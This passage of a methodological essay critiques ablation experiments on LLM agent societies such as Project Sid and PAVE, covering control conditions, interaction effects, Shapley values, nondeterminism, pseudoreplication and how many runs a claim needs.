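1. Over the first ten minutes, the constituents had five opportunities to pay.
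2. At minute 5 the agents gave feedback on the constitution, and at minute 6 the election manager turned it into proposed amendments.
3. The constituents voted at minute 7.
4. At minute 10 all agents received the amended constitution, and five more tax seasons followed.

Ahn and colleagues ran this experiment four times with pro-tax influencers and four times with anti-tax influencers. Before the amendment, constituents paid roughly the required 20%. Afterwards, payments rose under pro-tax influence and fell under anti-tax influence. In one anti-tax run, the amended rate was 5 to 10% and payments dropped to 9%.

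Influencers could have caused this in two ways. They could have changed the law through the vote, or they could have talked the constituents into paying more or less regardless of the law. To separate these, the researchers froze the constitution. Campaigning and feedback went on as before, but the text stayed the same whatever the agents proposed. If talk alone changed payments, payments should have moved in the frozen runs too. They stayed constant. For each side of the debate, the effect of amending the law is

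effect = (after − before, amendable law) − (after − before, frozen law)

In the anti-tax example, that is about (9 − 20) − 0 = −11 percentage points. Because the control blocks one step in the process without changing the agents' design, it supports the specific causal claim that, in these simulations, the amended text changed how much tax constituents paid and campaigning without an amendment did not.

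The sample anti-tax influencer's description includes the belief that the tax rate should be around 5 to 10%, the same range as in the amended constitution. A few agents did influence the law and, through it, what constituents put in the chests, but the researchers had written the figure. It is a separate question whether constituents who pay that rate are respecting a law or just following the latest text in their prompt.

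The ablation of the same society is much harder to interpret. The researchers removed the social, goal and grounding modules, with four more runs for each kind of influencer. Without those modules, payments rose after the amendment under both pro-tax and anti-tax influencers. Ahn and colleagues take this to show that specific PIANO modules were necessary for influence to spread among constituents, but the result can't show which of the three groups mattered because they were all removed at once.

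It is unclear which modules were removed. The methods section for the taxation experiment lists those three groups, but the figure caption refers to the report's baseline design, which keeps only skill execution, memory and the cognitive controller. Read literally, the caption means that the talking module was removed too. If so, the constituents couldn't interpret speech, and it would have been predictable without an experiment that influencers couldn't sway them.

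The process may have broken down because the influencers failed to persuade, the votes failed to reflect opinion, or the constituents failed to follow the new law. The texts of the amended constitutions would help narrow this down. For example, if payments still rose in an anti-tax run after the amendment lowered the rate, that would suggest the constituents weren't following the law. But the report doesn't include these texts for the ablated runs.

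The measured payment rate could also have changed even if the agents' attitudes to tax did not. Payment is a percentage of inventory, and an agent with poor grounding may gather little between tax seasons. If it deposits 4 of its 20 items, it pays 20%. If it then gathers nothing new and deposits another 4 of the remaining 16, it pays 25%.

A further set of runs would have helped:

| | Amendable constitution | Frozen constitution |
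|---|---|---|
| Full design | payments moved in the influencers' direction | payments stayed constant |
| Reduced design | payments rose under both kinds of influencer | not among the reported conditions |

The tests match Langley's factorial design, except that they lack one of its four conditions, reduced societies under a frozen constitution. If payments had also risen in that condition, amendments would not have caused the rise.

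### Culture in a single world

Ahn and colleagues based their cultural results on one simulation of 500 agents. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents stopped responding. Agents in the six towns and the surrounding countryside developed different interests. Those in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. The researchers also placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, in the town of Meadowbrook and tracked how its vocabulary spread.

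The report counts any agent that says "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, which would include an agent that says it has no interest in becoming a Pastafarian. Agents can move up this scale but never down, so the number who have reached a given level can't fall. The steady growth in that number over two hours shows that new agents kept using the words, but it shows much less about whether any agent continued to believe.

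Rural areas produced fewer memes per agent than towns, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that memes need a threshold population density. But they did not vary density. Towns and rural areas also differed in other ways, all 500 agents were in a single run, and they did no runs with the priests or any module removed. These results describe what happened once and are useful for deciding what to test.

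The best-supported causal claims in the report concern text that the researchers changed in one place, either the constitution or the community goal. The item test and the single-room test also support claims about individual modules, but only for agents outside a society. The society tests support weaker claims. Removing the social modules was associated with milder opinions in one pair of worlds and more uniform roles over three runs, and removing a larger bundle of modules changed how payments moved. None of the society ablations shows that a module is necessary, because none rules out agents reaching the same outcome another way.

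### Societies built since

No one appears to have published a replication of these ablations. According to its readme, the public *Project Sid* repository contains the technical report, and anyone rebuilding the specialization test from that report would have to guess the ablated prompt.

A later study, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), reports stable specialization among equally skilled agents. Its measure of lock-in levelled off at 0.972, and this convergence persisted in the ablations. Specialization may therefore depend less on any particular module than Project Sid suggests, although the two societies differ too much for a direct comparison.

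Newer models can also divide work in Minecraft itself. For *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a shared memory, the game's chat and one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon. Without assigned roles, the agents divided the work, wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. A stronger model may be able to do some of the work of PIANO's separate modules on its own. But the experiment had only one run and no comparison without the shared memory or the chat, so it can't establish how much either contributed.

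Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, the closest successor in size. Fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in a survival world with the goal of building a thriving civilization. They set up a ration ledger, permits and appointed operators, and after 22 deaths around the first night they mostly stayed in their shelters. An agent called Ada became the de facto leader, and Y Combinator attributes the hierarchy to the order of the agent directory, which listed Ada first. The software is open source, so anyone can test that explanation by shuffling the directory, rerunning the colony repeatedly, and checking whether the agent listed first tends to become leader.

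## Separating a module's effect from everything else its removal changes

When Altera's researchers removed social awareness from the Project Sid villagers, they may also have removed information about other villagers, a source of variety between prompts, and an instruction to stick to one task. Most ablations of agent societies have a similar problem. Deleting a module removes the function it is named after, but it also changes how much the model reads and how long the agent takes to act.

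An experimenter can tell these apart with an extra condition that takes away the function but keeps the side effect.

| What else the removal changes | Condition that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | Another agent's memories in place of the agent's own |
| Prompt length | Irrelevant text of equal length in the same position |
| Number of model calls and amount of computation | Equal numbers of calls, with the extra ones spent on an unrelated subject |
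| Differences between agents | A distinct but uninformative text for each agent |
| Timing | A delay as long as the module's calls |
| Text that other modules expect | A simpler substitute that writes in the same format |

### Did the module run, and did anything else change?

These controls can't isolate a module's effect if the two versions also differ by accident. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a store of past reasoning in a question-answering system made of several cooperating agents. On one benchmark, the store appeared to raise accuracy by 37 percentage points, but only one of the two versions had the corrected code for reading the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer. When both versions used the same code, the gain fell to 1 point. The team also found that in all their earlier ablations, the system had never read the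 records it stored, so they had been comparing two systems that didn't use memory.

These problems take little work to remedy. The software should count how often each module runs, and the experimenter should check that the requests the two versions send to the model differ in exactly one field.

That comparison can't detect differences in timing. Son and colleagues ran the version with memory first in all eight of their final pairs, during a period when their servers slowed by a factor of about 3.5. The version without memory gave up on 20 questions and the version with memory on 1, but they can't tell whether the missing memory or the running order caused the difference. Alternating the order would have helped separate the two explanations.

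Timing can also matter inside a simulation. Minecraft keeps running while the model generates a response, so an agent that has lost a slow module may reach iron ore before its neighbours. Adding a delay to that agent equal to the one the module caused removes the advantage. The problem doesn't arise in simulations that advance only after every agent has responded.

### Information, length and computation

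Giving an agent another agent's memories tests whether the content of memory matters. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* did this with saved copies of two agents, one with an authoritarian persona, in all four combinations of persona and memory. Replacing the authoritarian agent's persona moved it 0.22 from the original on the study's scale, and replacing its memory moved it a similar distance, 0.24. The swap covers only two agents in one world, but every version had a memory to read, so it isolates the effect of memory content better than emptying the memory would have.

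A gentler ablation scrambles the records instead of removing them. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents keep statistics on five peers and use them to decide whom to consult. The control assigns each peer's record to a different peer, so the prompt keeps its format and roughly its length, but the link between name and reputation is weakened. About a third of the records that described agents with useful evidence were still assigned to such an agent after the shuffle, so the control may understate the value of knowing one's peers.

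Even when swapping an agent's memory changes its behaviour, the agent may not be using the fact that was altered. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) swapped the stored memories of robot-control models. Swapping in memories with a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes, and swapping in memories with the same fact changed 13.1%. Reinstalling the original memory with a minimal numerical disturbance changed 11.9%. Most of the apparent effect of memory content therefore came from the disturbance itself.

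*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a written skill removes guidance but also shortens the prompt, so prompt length needs its own control. *RoutePrism* (2026) studies how the order in which a memory is built affects later answers. It added neutral padding inside the memory field until the paired prompts had exactly the same number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The difference in answers remained, so length didn't explain it.

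Padding used to control for prompt length has to replace the right text. *More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five modules (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) in a single question-answering agent. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, tools alone scored 0.233 out of 1, averaged over ten seeds, and all five modules scored 0.177. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, Liu compared real modules with meaningless text of the same length. Four real modules scored 0.177 and the padding scored 0.024.

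But agents without tools also score 0.024, so the padding evidently replaced the tool module too. The comparison shows the modules work better than gibberish. To learn whether length caused the drop from 0.233 to 0.177, Liu would have had to keep the tools and pad the rest of the prompt.

Researchers who compare a team with a single agent need to account for differences in computation. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) notes that if only the number of steps is held constant, a team whose members make N calls per step gets about N times the computation. It therefore stops every arm at the same total number of calls. *PACE* (2026), a reanalysis of published comparisons, shows that the result also depends heavily on the baseline. In one set, teams beat a single answer from one model in 42% of comparisons, but they beat a model that voted over several of its own answers in only 25%. The lower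 figure is biased slightly against the teams because the published baseline was the best of several scores.

Equal calls still don't guarantee equal computation, because some calls involve more reasoning than others. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched the number of reasoning tokens it requested, because it had no reliable way to match the number used. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, actual use was 1,267 by one count.

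For a module inside an agent, it also matters whether the software keeps the text that the substitute calls produce. If it discards the text, the extra calls can affect only timing and cost. A fair control for reflection would have the agent write about something unrelated just as often and store the result where its reflections would have gone.

The same idea would test the effect of variety in Project Sid. Each villager could receive a different paragraph with no news about the neighbours, such as a description of a painting. If the villagers still became farmers and guards, differences between their prompts would be enough to explain the roles.

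A module may also supply text that the rest of the agent needs to work at all, which is Newell's old problem of a system that can't run without the part. In Ming Liu's experiment, the tool module included the command for submitting an answer. Configurations with the module averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043, and Liu acknowledges that the gap reflects access to the command as well as the value of tools.

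A simpler approach is to replace a module with a weaker version instead of removing it. In *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules each run on either a weak default model or the model under test. The agent keeps working in all 16 combinations, but the comparison only measures the benefit of a better planner over a poor one, which may be small even if the agent would fail with no planner.

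### Two modules and four scores

Suppose the controls are in place and an experimenter wants to know how much memory and planning each contribute to a village's harvest, scored from 0 to 100.

| | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 20 | 25 |
| With memory | 50 | 80 |

The two modules together add 60 points. If the experimenter removes planning first, the score falls from 80 to 50, and removing memory next lowers it to 20, so each module appears to add 30 points. In the opposite order, removing memory lowers the score by 55 points and removing planning then lowers it by only 5. Smallville's cumulative removals followed one such order. More commonly, experimenters remove each module separately from the full design, which gives an effect of 55 points for memory and 30 for planning. These effects add up to 85 points, more than the 60 that the modules add together.

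The discrepancy comes from the interaction effect:

interaction = both − memory only − planning only + neither = 80 − 50 − 25 + 20 = 25

Planning adds 5 points without memory and 30 with it. Memory adds 30 points without planning and 55 with it. The difference in both cases is 25 points, which is the interaction between the two modules. Removing either module from the full design loses the whole interaction, so an ablation table that removes each one separately counts those 25 points twice.

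Shapley averaging divides them. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it shares out a group's earnings among the members, and *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applied it to experiments that damage several parts of an organism at once. The value of module i is its average contribution over every order in which one could add the modules:

value of i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S with i) − score(S) ]

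Here n is the number of modules and |S| is the number already present. Two modules can be added in two orders, so memory's value is (30 + 55) / 2 = 42.5 and planning's is (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5. The values add up to 60, the combined effect of the two modules.

Whether memory's Shapley value of 42.5 is the right number depends on the question. Someone who plans to delete memory from the finished village should expect to lose 55 points. The Shapley values also don't show the interaction between memory and planning, since they would be the same in a village where memory always added 42.5 points and planning always added 17.5. If a paper reports all four scores, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

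### What damage fails to reveal

Now suppose that either memory or planning alone raises the score from 20 to 80, and that having both adds nothing more. Removing just one then has no effect, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that both are useless, although removing both would lower the score by 60 points. The interaction is 80 − 80 − 80 + 20 = −60, and the Shapley value of each module is 30.

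In the microprocessor experiment, nearly half of the transistors seemed not to matter, but single removals can't show which were idle and which had a backup. For the transistors that did matter, Jonas and Kording thought a narrower task, such as repeating one mathematical operation, would have revealed more about their function. The equivalent for an agent is a test that needs little besides the module's supposed function, like Project Sid's single-room test of whether an agent could follow Lila's changing feelings. A whole village's harvest is a broader test, like whether the processor can start Donkey Kong, because it depends on many functions at once.

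In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a small network that had learned to play Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections barely affected the score, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Shapley averaging over combinations of lesions ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron. The contradiction between the two single removals is enough to show that a part can look dispensable because the experimenter removed too much. This conclusion holds even if Shapley values, on which the ranking depends, are the wrong definition of importance.

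Agent modules can behave in a similar way. In Ming Liu's single-seed sweep of all 32 module combinations, the agent with tools, reasoning and reflection scored 0.271. It scored 0.212 without reasoning and 0.217 without reflection, so a reader of a standard ablation table would conclude that both modules help. But with both removed, it scored 0.284. The averages over ten seeds follow the same pattern (0.220, 0.193, 0.215 and 0.233), but the difference between keeping both modules and removing both is well within the noise.

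It isn't clear how common large interactions are. A statistical model with no interaction terms accounted for about 92% of the variation in Liu's 32 scores, probably because the tool module mattered so much more than the rest. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger language model, most of the configurations Liu tested scored nearly the same. Still, an experimenter has to run some combinations to find out whether interactions are small.

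### Paying for the combinations

A full factorial design needs 2ⁿ conditions for n modules. A Project Sid agent has ten modules, which gives 1,024 conditions, or 5,120 runs if each condition is run five times. Removing one module at a time needs only 11 conditions, including the one with all modules intact.

A fractional factorial design needs fewer runs because it tests only a selected subset of the combinations, but some effects then can't be told apart. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five design choices in small language models this way, using the 16 of the 32 combinations in which an odd number of choices is switched on. This design separates the five individual effects from the ten pairwise interactions. But each pairwise estimate also includes the three-way interaction of the other three choices, so the experimenter has to assume that this interaction is small.

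That assumption can fail. Ming Liu's data contain a possible three-way interaction among tools, reasoning and reflection, a finding Liu calls exploratory. The same half-size design would have added this interaction to the estimate for planning and memory, and a reader would have credited that pair with an effect of the other three modules.

Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations makes more effects impossible to tell apart. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent in 8 of the 16 possible combinations. This design separates individual effects from pairwise interactions, but it mixes the pairwise interactions with one another. The researchers sensibly added the combination that their estimates predicted would be best, which was not among the eight. They also warn that two of the components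 used the same checking tool, and no choice of combinations can remove that overlap.

Standard designs of these two kinds need 128 and 32 conditions for ten modules. That is still a lot for a society of 50 agents, so a researcher who cares about two of the modules may do better to run all four combinations of those two and leave the other eight unchanged.

### Did someone write the effect into the simulator?

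Some modules produce the reported outcome directly. Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, proposes a check for this. For any behaviour that seems to emerge from interaction, the researcher

1. identifies the code that could produce it by design,
2. switches that code off and keeps the seeds, settings and other modules fixed,
3. measures again, and
4. reports the effect as an artifact if it disappears, or as a candidate finding if it survives.

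Liu demonstrates the check on a simulator whose agents are simple probability distributions over ten categories, not language models. The outcome measure is the distance of the agents' outputs from an even spread over the categories, divided by the same distance for text agents working in isolation. The simulator contained a few lines of code that added noise and a shift to every image agent's output. With those lines on, the ratio averaged 1.40 when agents exchanged "images" and 0.84 when they exchanged text, which made images appear to spread influence more strongly. With the lines off, the image ratio fell to 0.87 and the text ratio didn't change. Image agents that never communicated also had ratios of about 1.5 with the lines on and about 1 with them off, so interaction did not cause the increase.

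This is a good habit for anyone who builds a simulator, and the isolated agents are the best part of the demonstration. But the fourth step goes too far. News of Isabella's party couldn't have spread through Smallville without memory, but that doesn't make its spread an artifact. If an effect disappears when a module is removed, the module was needed for it in that configuration. To call the effect an artifact, the researcher also has to show that the module builds in the outcome, as the noise lines did. The check can find only code that someone thinks to suspect, and fixing the seeds works less well with a hosted language model, because the experimenter may not control its randomness.

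In a test with real models, Zewen Liu found a ratio of 1.72 when GPT-4o-mini agents saw real images and 1.02 when they exchanged text, and took this as support for the effect that the ablation had removed. But the image groups had three agents and the text groups five, and the experiment had no isolated agents looking at images, so the images may simply have changed what each agent wrote. The ratio is also sensitive to the number of categories, since the same image condition in the simulator gives 0.88 with three categories and 2.87 with twenty. Liu says the protocol has so far been validated only in simulation.

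### Removing one rule from PAVE

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner removal than most. The researchers extended Smallville's software into a town with traffic lights and gave its agents four modules for deciding when to break a rule. One module scores how legitimate a violation would be. The next decides whether to comply, subject to a "legitimacy gate" that requires compliance if the score is below the agent's personal threshold. The researchers removed only the gate, left the scores in place, and ran GPT-4o agents five times in each condition. They also tested a plain Smallville agent with none of the four modules.

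| Rate | Full PAVE | Without the gate | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking after seeing others do it | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Breaking unrelated rules during a fire | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Obeying a traffic officer | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The gate clearly matters in this design, but it is also an instruction in the prompt that when the legitimacy score is below the threshold, "the decision MUST be comply". Removing it therefore shows that GPT-4o follows an instruction to comply, and that a low legitimacy score has less influence without that instruction. It doesn't show that agents have a separate capacity for judging legitimacy. The removal may also change how the rest of the prompt works. The list of considerations that follows, including the advice that a high benefit favours breaking the rule, was meant only for cases that pass the gate, but without the gate it may apply to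 every decision.

Yehia and colleagues' explanation for the jaywalking is doubtful. They say that without the gate, a raised score for what other people are doing passes unchecked into the decision. But in their prompt they define that score as the share of neighbours who comply, and tell the model that a high value favours compliance. In their worked example the score rises from 50 to 75 when the agent sees two jaywalkers, although by that definition it should fall. Either the module misread the scene or the published prompt differs from the one that ran, and either way the ablation can't establish the mechanism.

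Removing the gate also doesn't turn a PAVE agent into a plain one, so the other modules evidently affect behavior. Agents without the gate still obeyed the officer 78% of the time, and during the fire they broke traffic rules to escape at a rate of 0.86, compared with 0.12 for plain agents. To test whether the gate would work without the other modules, researchers could add one sentence telling the plain agent to obey traffic rules unless obeying would put someone in danger. If that sentence alone reduced jaywalking from 0.58 to about 0.04, resistance to peer pressure wouldn't require the four modules.

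## How many runs a claim needs

Yehia and colleagues ran PAVE five times in each condition, and Project Sid's society tests used one to four runs. Whether these numbers are enough depends on the size of the effect and how much the outcome varies between runs of the same configuration.

### Why runs of one configuration diverge

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible versions. Most differences between versions would be harmless in a chatbot, but in an agent society they can spread from one agent to the next.

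Researchers can turn off the random draw by setting the model's temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, identical requests to a hosted model can get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give different answers to identical requests at temperature 0. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the amount of traffic on the server can change which one a villager says.

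Rounding also matters when sampling is on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can avoid the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, such as the software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), model-serving frameworks have begun to adopt this approach. Researchers who use a hosted model depend on what its provider offers.

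The order in which agents act is another source of variation. If a shop has one pickaxe left, the first agent to ask gets it. In a world like Minecraft, which keeps running while the models generate their responses, a slow server response can change which agent asks first.

Early accidents can persist because later agents build on them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had 13 populations of language models recommend songs from a list of 48, with eight parallel worlds for each level of social influence. The populations' departures from independent judgement persisted as recommendations accumulated, but developed differently across models and worlds. The study measures unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share across all 28 pairs of worlds, so it could not be measured with only one world.

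### What a seed fixes and what it leaves free

A seed sets the starting point of a random-number generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. If the model, its input, the sampling method and the numerical computation are also fixed, even randomly sampled text will repeat. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't prevent a web page from changing or ensure that a hosted service processes a request under the same conditions. In many agent societies, the seed controls only the simulated world.

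PAVE's seed slightly varies when the scripted jaywalkers cross and where the officers stand (within one tile), and it sets the order in which the software processes the agents. The temperature was 0, and three of the four language models ran on hosted services. All five runs used the same ten personas and the same rule-breaking threshold for each agent, which GPT-4o had set once from the persona. The spread between seeds therefore reflects how sensitive the results are to small changes in timing and position, plus any variation introduced by the hosted services. It can't show whether ten different personalities would have behaved the same way.

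In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) study a single agent that has to decide when to recheck stored knowledge that may be out of date. They explain that their seed fixes the changes in the agent's world, but the model's sampling remains random. Rerunning a seed therefore gives the same world but not the same score, so they base their claims on comparisons across seeds and never on a single run.

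A researcher can measure variation from the random seed and from the language model separately, as *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) does. The first test replaced the language model with a small neural network and ran a billion agents with five different seeds. The spread between runs was less than a ten-thousandth of the average. The second test used one seed for five runs of a million agents, with the live model handling half the interactions, so any spread had to come from the model. This second test is also useful in a small society, where the seed has little effect on the outcome if five runs with one seed differ as much as five runs with different seeds.

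### Agents in one run are not separate observations

Zheng and colleagues count a whole interacting population as one replicate because agents that share a history are not independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting dependent observations as independent. Its example is a simulated network in which a million data packets from one run are not a million independent tests.

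The size of the error depends on the within-run correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. At ρ = 0, agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and at ρ = 1 all agents in a run have the same outcome. With m agents per run, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

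design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 25 agents per run and a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13. Four such runs contain 100 agents but provide only as much information about the average as about eight independent agents (100 / 13). A confidence interval calculated as if all 100 were independent will be too narrow by a factor of √13, or about 3.6.

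Larger societies don't solve this problem. With 1,000 agents in each of the four runs, the effective number is still about eight, because it can't exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation ρ. The correlation can also be negative. If a village needs only two guards, each agent that takes the job makes the others less likely to take it. Treating agents as independent would then overstate the uncertainty.

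A single run can't show how large ρ is. It is safest to summarize each run by one number, such as attendance or the average tax payment, and calculate statistics from those numbers, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends. Yehia and colleagues did this by averaging over agents within each seed. Wu and colleagues had 1,016 matched pairs of observations for one comparison but treated the 11 seeds as the independent units.

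### The arithmetic of few runs

Once each run is summarized as a single number, standard formulas show what a given number of runs can establish. The table assumes that runs are independent and their outcomes are roughly bell-shaped. "SD" is the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration.

| Runs per condition | Half-width of the 95% interval for one condition's average | Smallest possible p in a two-sided rank test | Difference detectable with 80% power |
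|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 SD | 0.10 | 3.1 SD |
| 4 | 1.6 SD | 0.029 | 2.4 SD |
| 5 | 1.2 SD | 0.008 | 2.0 SD |
| 10 | 0.72 SD | below 0.001 | 1.3 SD |
| 17 | 0.51 SD | below 0.001 | 1.0 SD |
| 30 | 0.37 SD | below 0.001 | 0.74 SD |

A confidence interval from three runs is wide partly because the average is imprecise, but mostly because three numbers give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. To account for this, the formula multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the roughly 2 used for large samples.

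The rank test orders all the runs from lowest to highest and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two conditions at least as well. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to choose which of the six runs belong to the first condition. Two of these separate the conditions perfectly, one giving the first condition the three highest values and the other the three lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Project Sid's specialization experiment had three runs per condition, so its result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, however different the villages were.

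Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. With a t-test at the 0.05 threshold, an experimenter needs 17 runs per condition for 80% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation, and 64 for half a standard deviation.

In the hypothetical village from earlier, with five runs per condition, the estimated effect of planning is 3 villagers, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3. Planning probably helped, but how much is uncertain. With only the first three runs per condition, the estimate would have been 3.3, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.8, which includes zero.

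A few runs are enough if the effect is large. Jaywalking increased when PAVE's legitimacy gate was removed, and the published standard errors imply an interval of about 0.13 to 0.57 for the increase. Five seeds therefore support the claim that the gate reduced jaywalking in that configuration, but they don't give a precise estimate of the reduction. In *ERRAND*, one step in the design appeared to add 3.3 percentage points to the agent's success rate, but with three seeds the interval was −4.1 to 10.8, and Wu and colleagues reported the step as unresolved.

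Studies vary widely in how many runs they use. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on planning and scheduling problems, repeats one configuration three times and reports the standard deviations as descriptive only, without confidence intervals. *SocioVerse2* uses three runs per language model on its standard tasks but reports only one run of its long economic simulations, citing the cost of repeating them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulated labour market, uses 5 to 25 runs per condition and calculates its intervals from runs or whole markets. One team ran a simulated technology forum 30 times.

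### Pairing runs by seed

Experimenters can sometimes get more out of the same number of runs by using the same seeds in both conditions. If seed 7 creates a village with poor soil, the harvest will probably be low with or without the planning module, and the poor soil cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. With n pairs, the same standard deviation σ in both conditions, and a correlation ρ between the two results for a seed,

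variance of the average difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between paired runs, not between agents in the same run. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 90% compared with independent runs, where ρ = 0.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. The households and government learned by reinforcement learning and did not use a language model. Sharma ran each of 22 seeds in both versions, then analysed the 44 runs first as pairs and then as if they were independent.

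When the government's goal combined economic output and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. The correlation between paired runs was 0.96. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027 and the independent one was −0.097 to 0.018, so only the paired interval excluded zero. When the goal was output alone, the correlation fell to 0.68. Pairing also narrowed that interval, to between −0.054 and 0.006, but it still included zero.

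Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because the learning process settled into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed determined which one, with or without a basic income. This explanation requires the seed to control nearly all the randomness, which it often doesn't with language-model agents. If the seeded world accounts for 20% of the variation between runs and the model's sampling accounts for the rest, the correlation is about 0.2, and ten pairs give only about as much precision as 12 independent runs per condition.

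Pairing can also widen the interval when runs are few, because a paired analysis estimates the variation from n differences instead of 2n outcomes, which makes the estimate less reliable. With three pairs, pairing typically narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. With five pairs, the threshold is about 0.31. Sharma overlooks this effect in stating that any positive correlation makes the interval narrower, although the effect hardly matters with 22 seeds.

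Experimenters can increase the correlation between paired runs by giving them more in common than a seed. Wu and colleagues ran both versions of each pair on the same server, so differences between machines cancelled out. The paired towns in *Infected Smallville* shared their entire first day.

### Deciding when to stop

Adding runs until p falls below 0.05 is a bad stopping rule because each new test is another chance of a false positive. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the number of runs in advance. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes power analysis as a rigorous way to choose that number for agent-based models, although its own exploration used five runs at each of 200 settings. A power analysis needs an estimate of the standard deviation, and a small pilot gives only a rough one. After five pilot runs, the true standard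 deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, reject significance tests for simulations altogether. Their reason is that a modeller with a cheap simulation can make almost any difference significant, however trivial, by running it enough times. They propose the Ω test instead:

1. Run the simulation at least 30 times.
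2. For each outcome, calculate Z = 100 × variance / average.
3. Add one run and calculate how much Z changes.
4. Stop when the change has stayed below a threshold Ω for a fixed number of consecutive runs, for every outcome.

The researcher chooses Ω beforehand and reports it with the final number of runs. Because the rule doesn't depend on which condition is ahead, it doesn't favour positive results the way stopping at p < 0.05 does.

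But Z in the Ω test depends on the units, so measuring attendance as a percentage instead of a proportion makes Z 100 times larger and changes when the test stops. For paired runs, Lofgren and colleagues advise tracking the variance of the difference. If a module has little effect, however, the average difference is near zero, and dividing by it makes Z unstable. Even when the variance is stable, the estimate may not be precise enough for the claim.

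Their worry about excessive runs rarely applies to agent societies, because few teams can afford even the 30 runs at which the test begins. A more useful rule for an expensive simulation is to decide how large a difference would matter, estimate the variation from a pilot, and fix the number of runs before comparing conditions. The plan can allow for extra runs. Wu and colleagues had authorized them in advance for the matched-pairs comparison, and going from 8 seeds to 11 changed the estimated gain only from 4.2 to 4.9 percentage points.

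### When runs end in different places

These calculations all concern averages, which can misrepresent a society with more than one stable outcome. Suppose the village meeting draws ten people in half of the runs and nobody in the other half. The average attendance is five, but no run has five attendees. A module might make the meeting succeed more often without changing how many people come when it does, and this could produce the same average as a small increase in every run.

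In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a belief spreading through a society of language models had two typical outcomes in every condition. The pattern recurred with a second model and when the belief concerned commuting times instead of temperature. Consensus also sustained itself once the agents reached it, so the outcome depended on the population's history as well as its current conditions.

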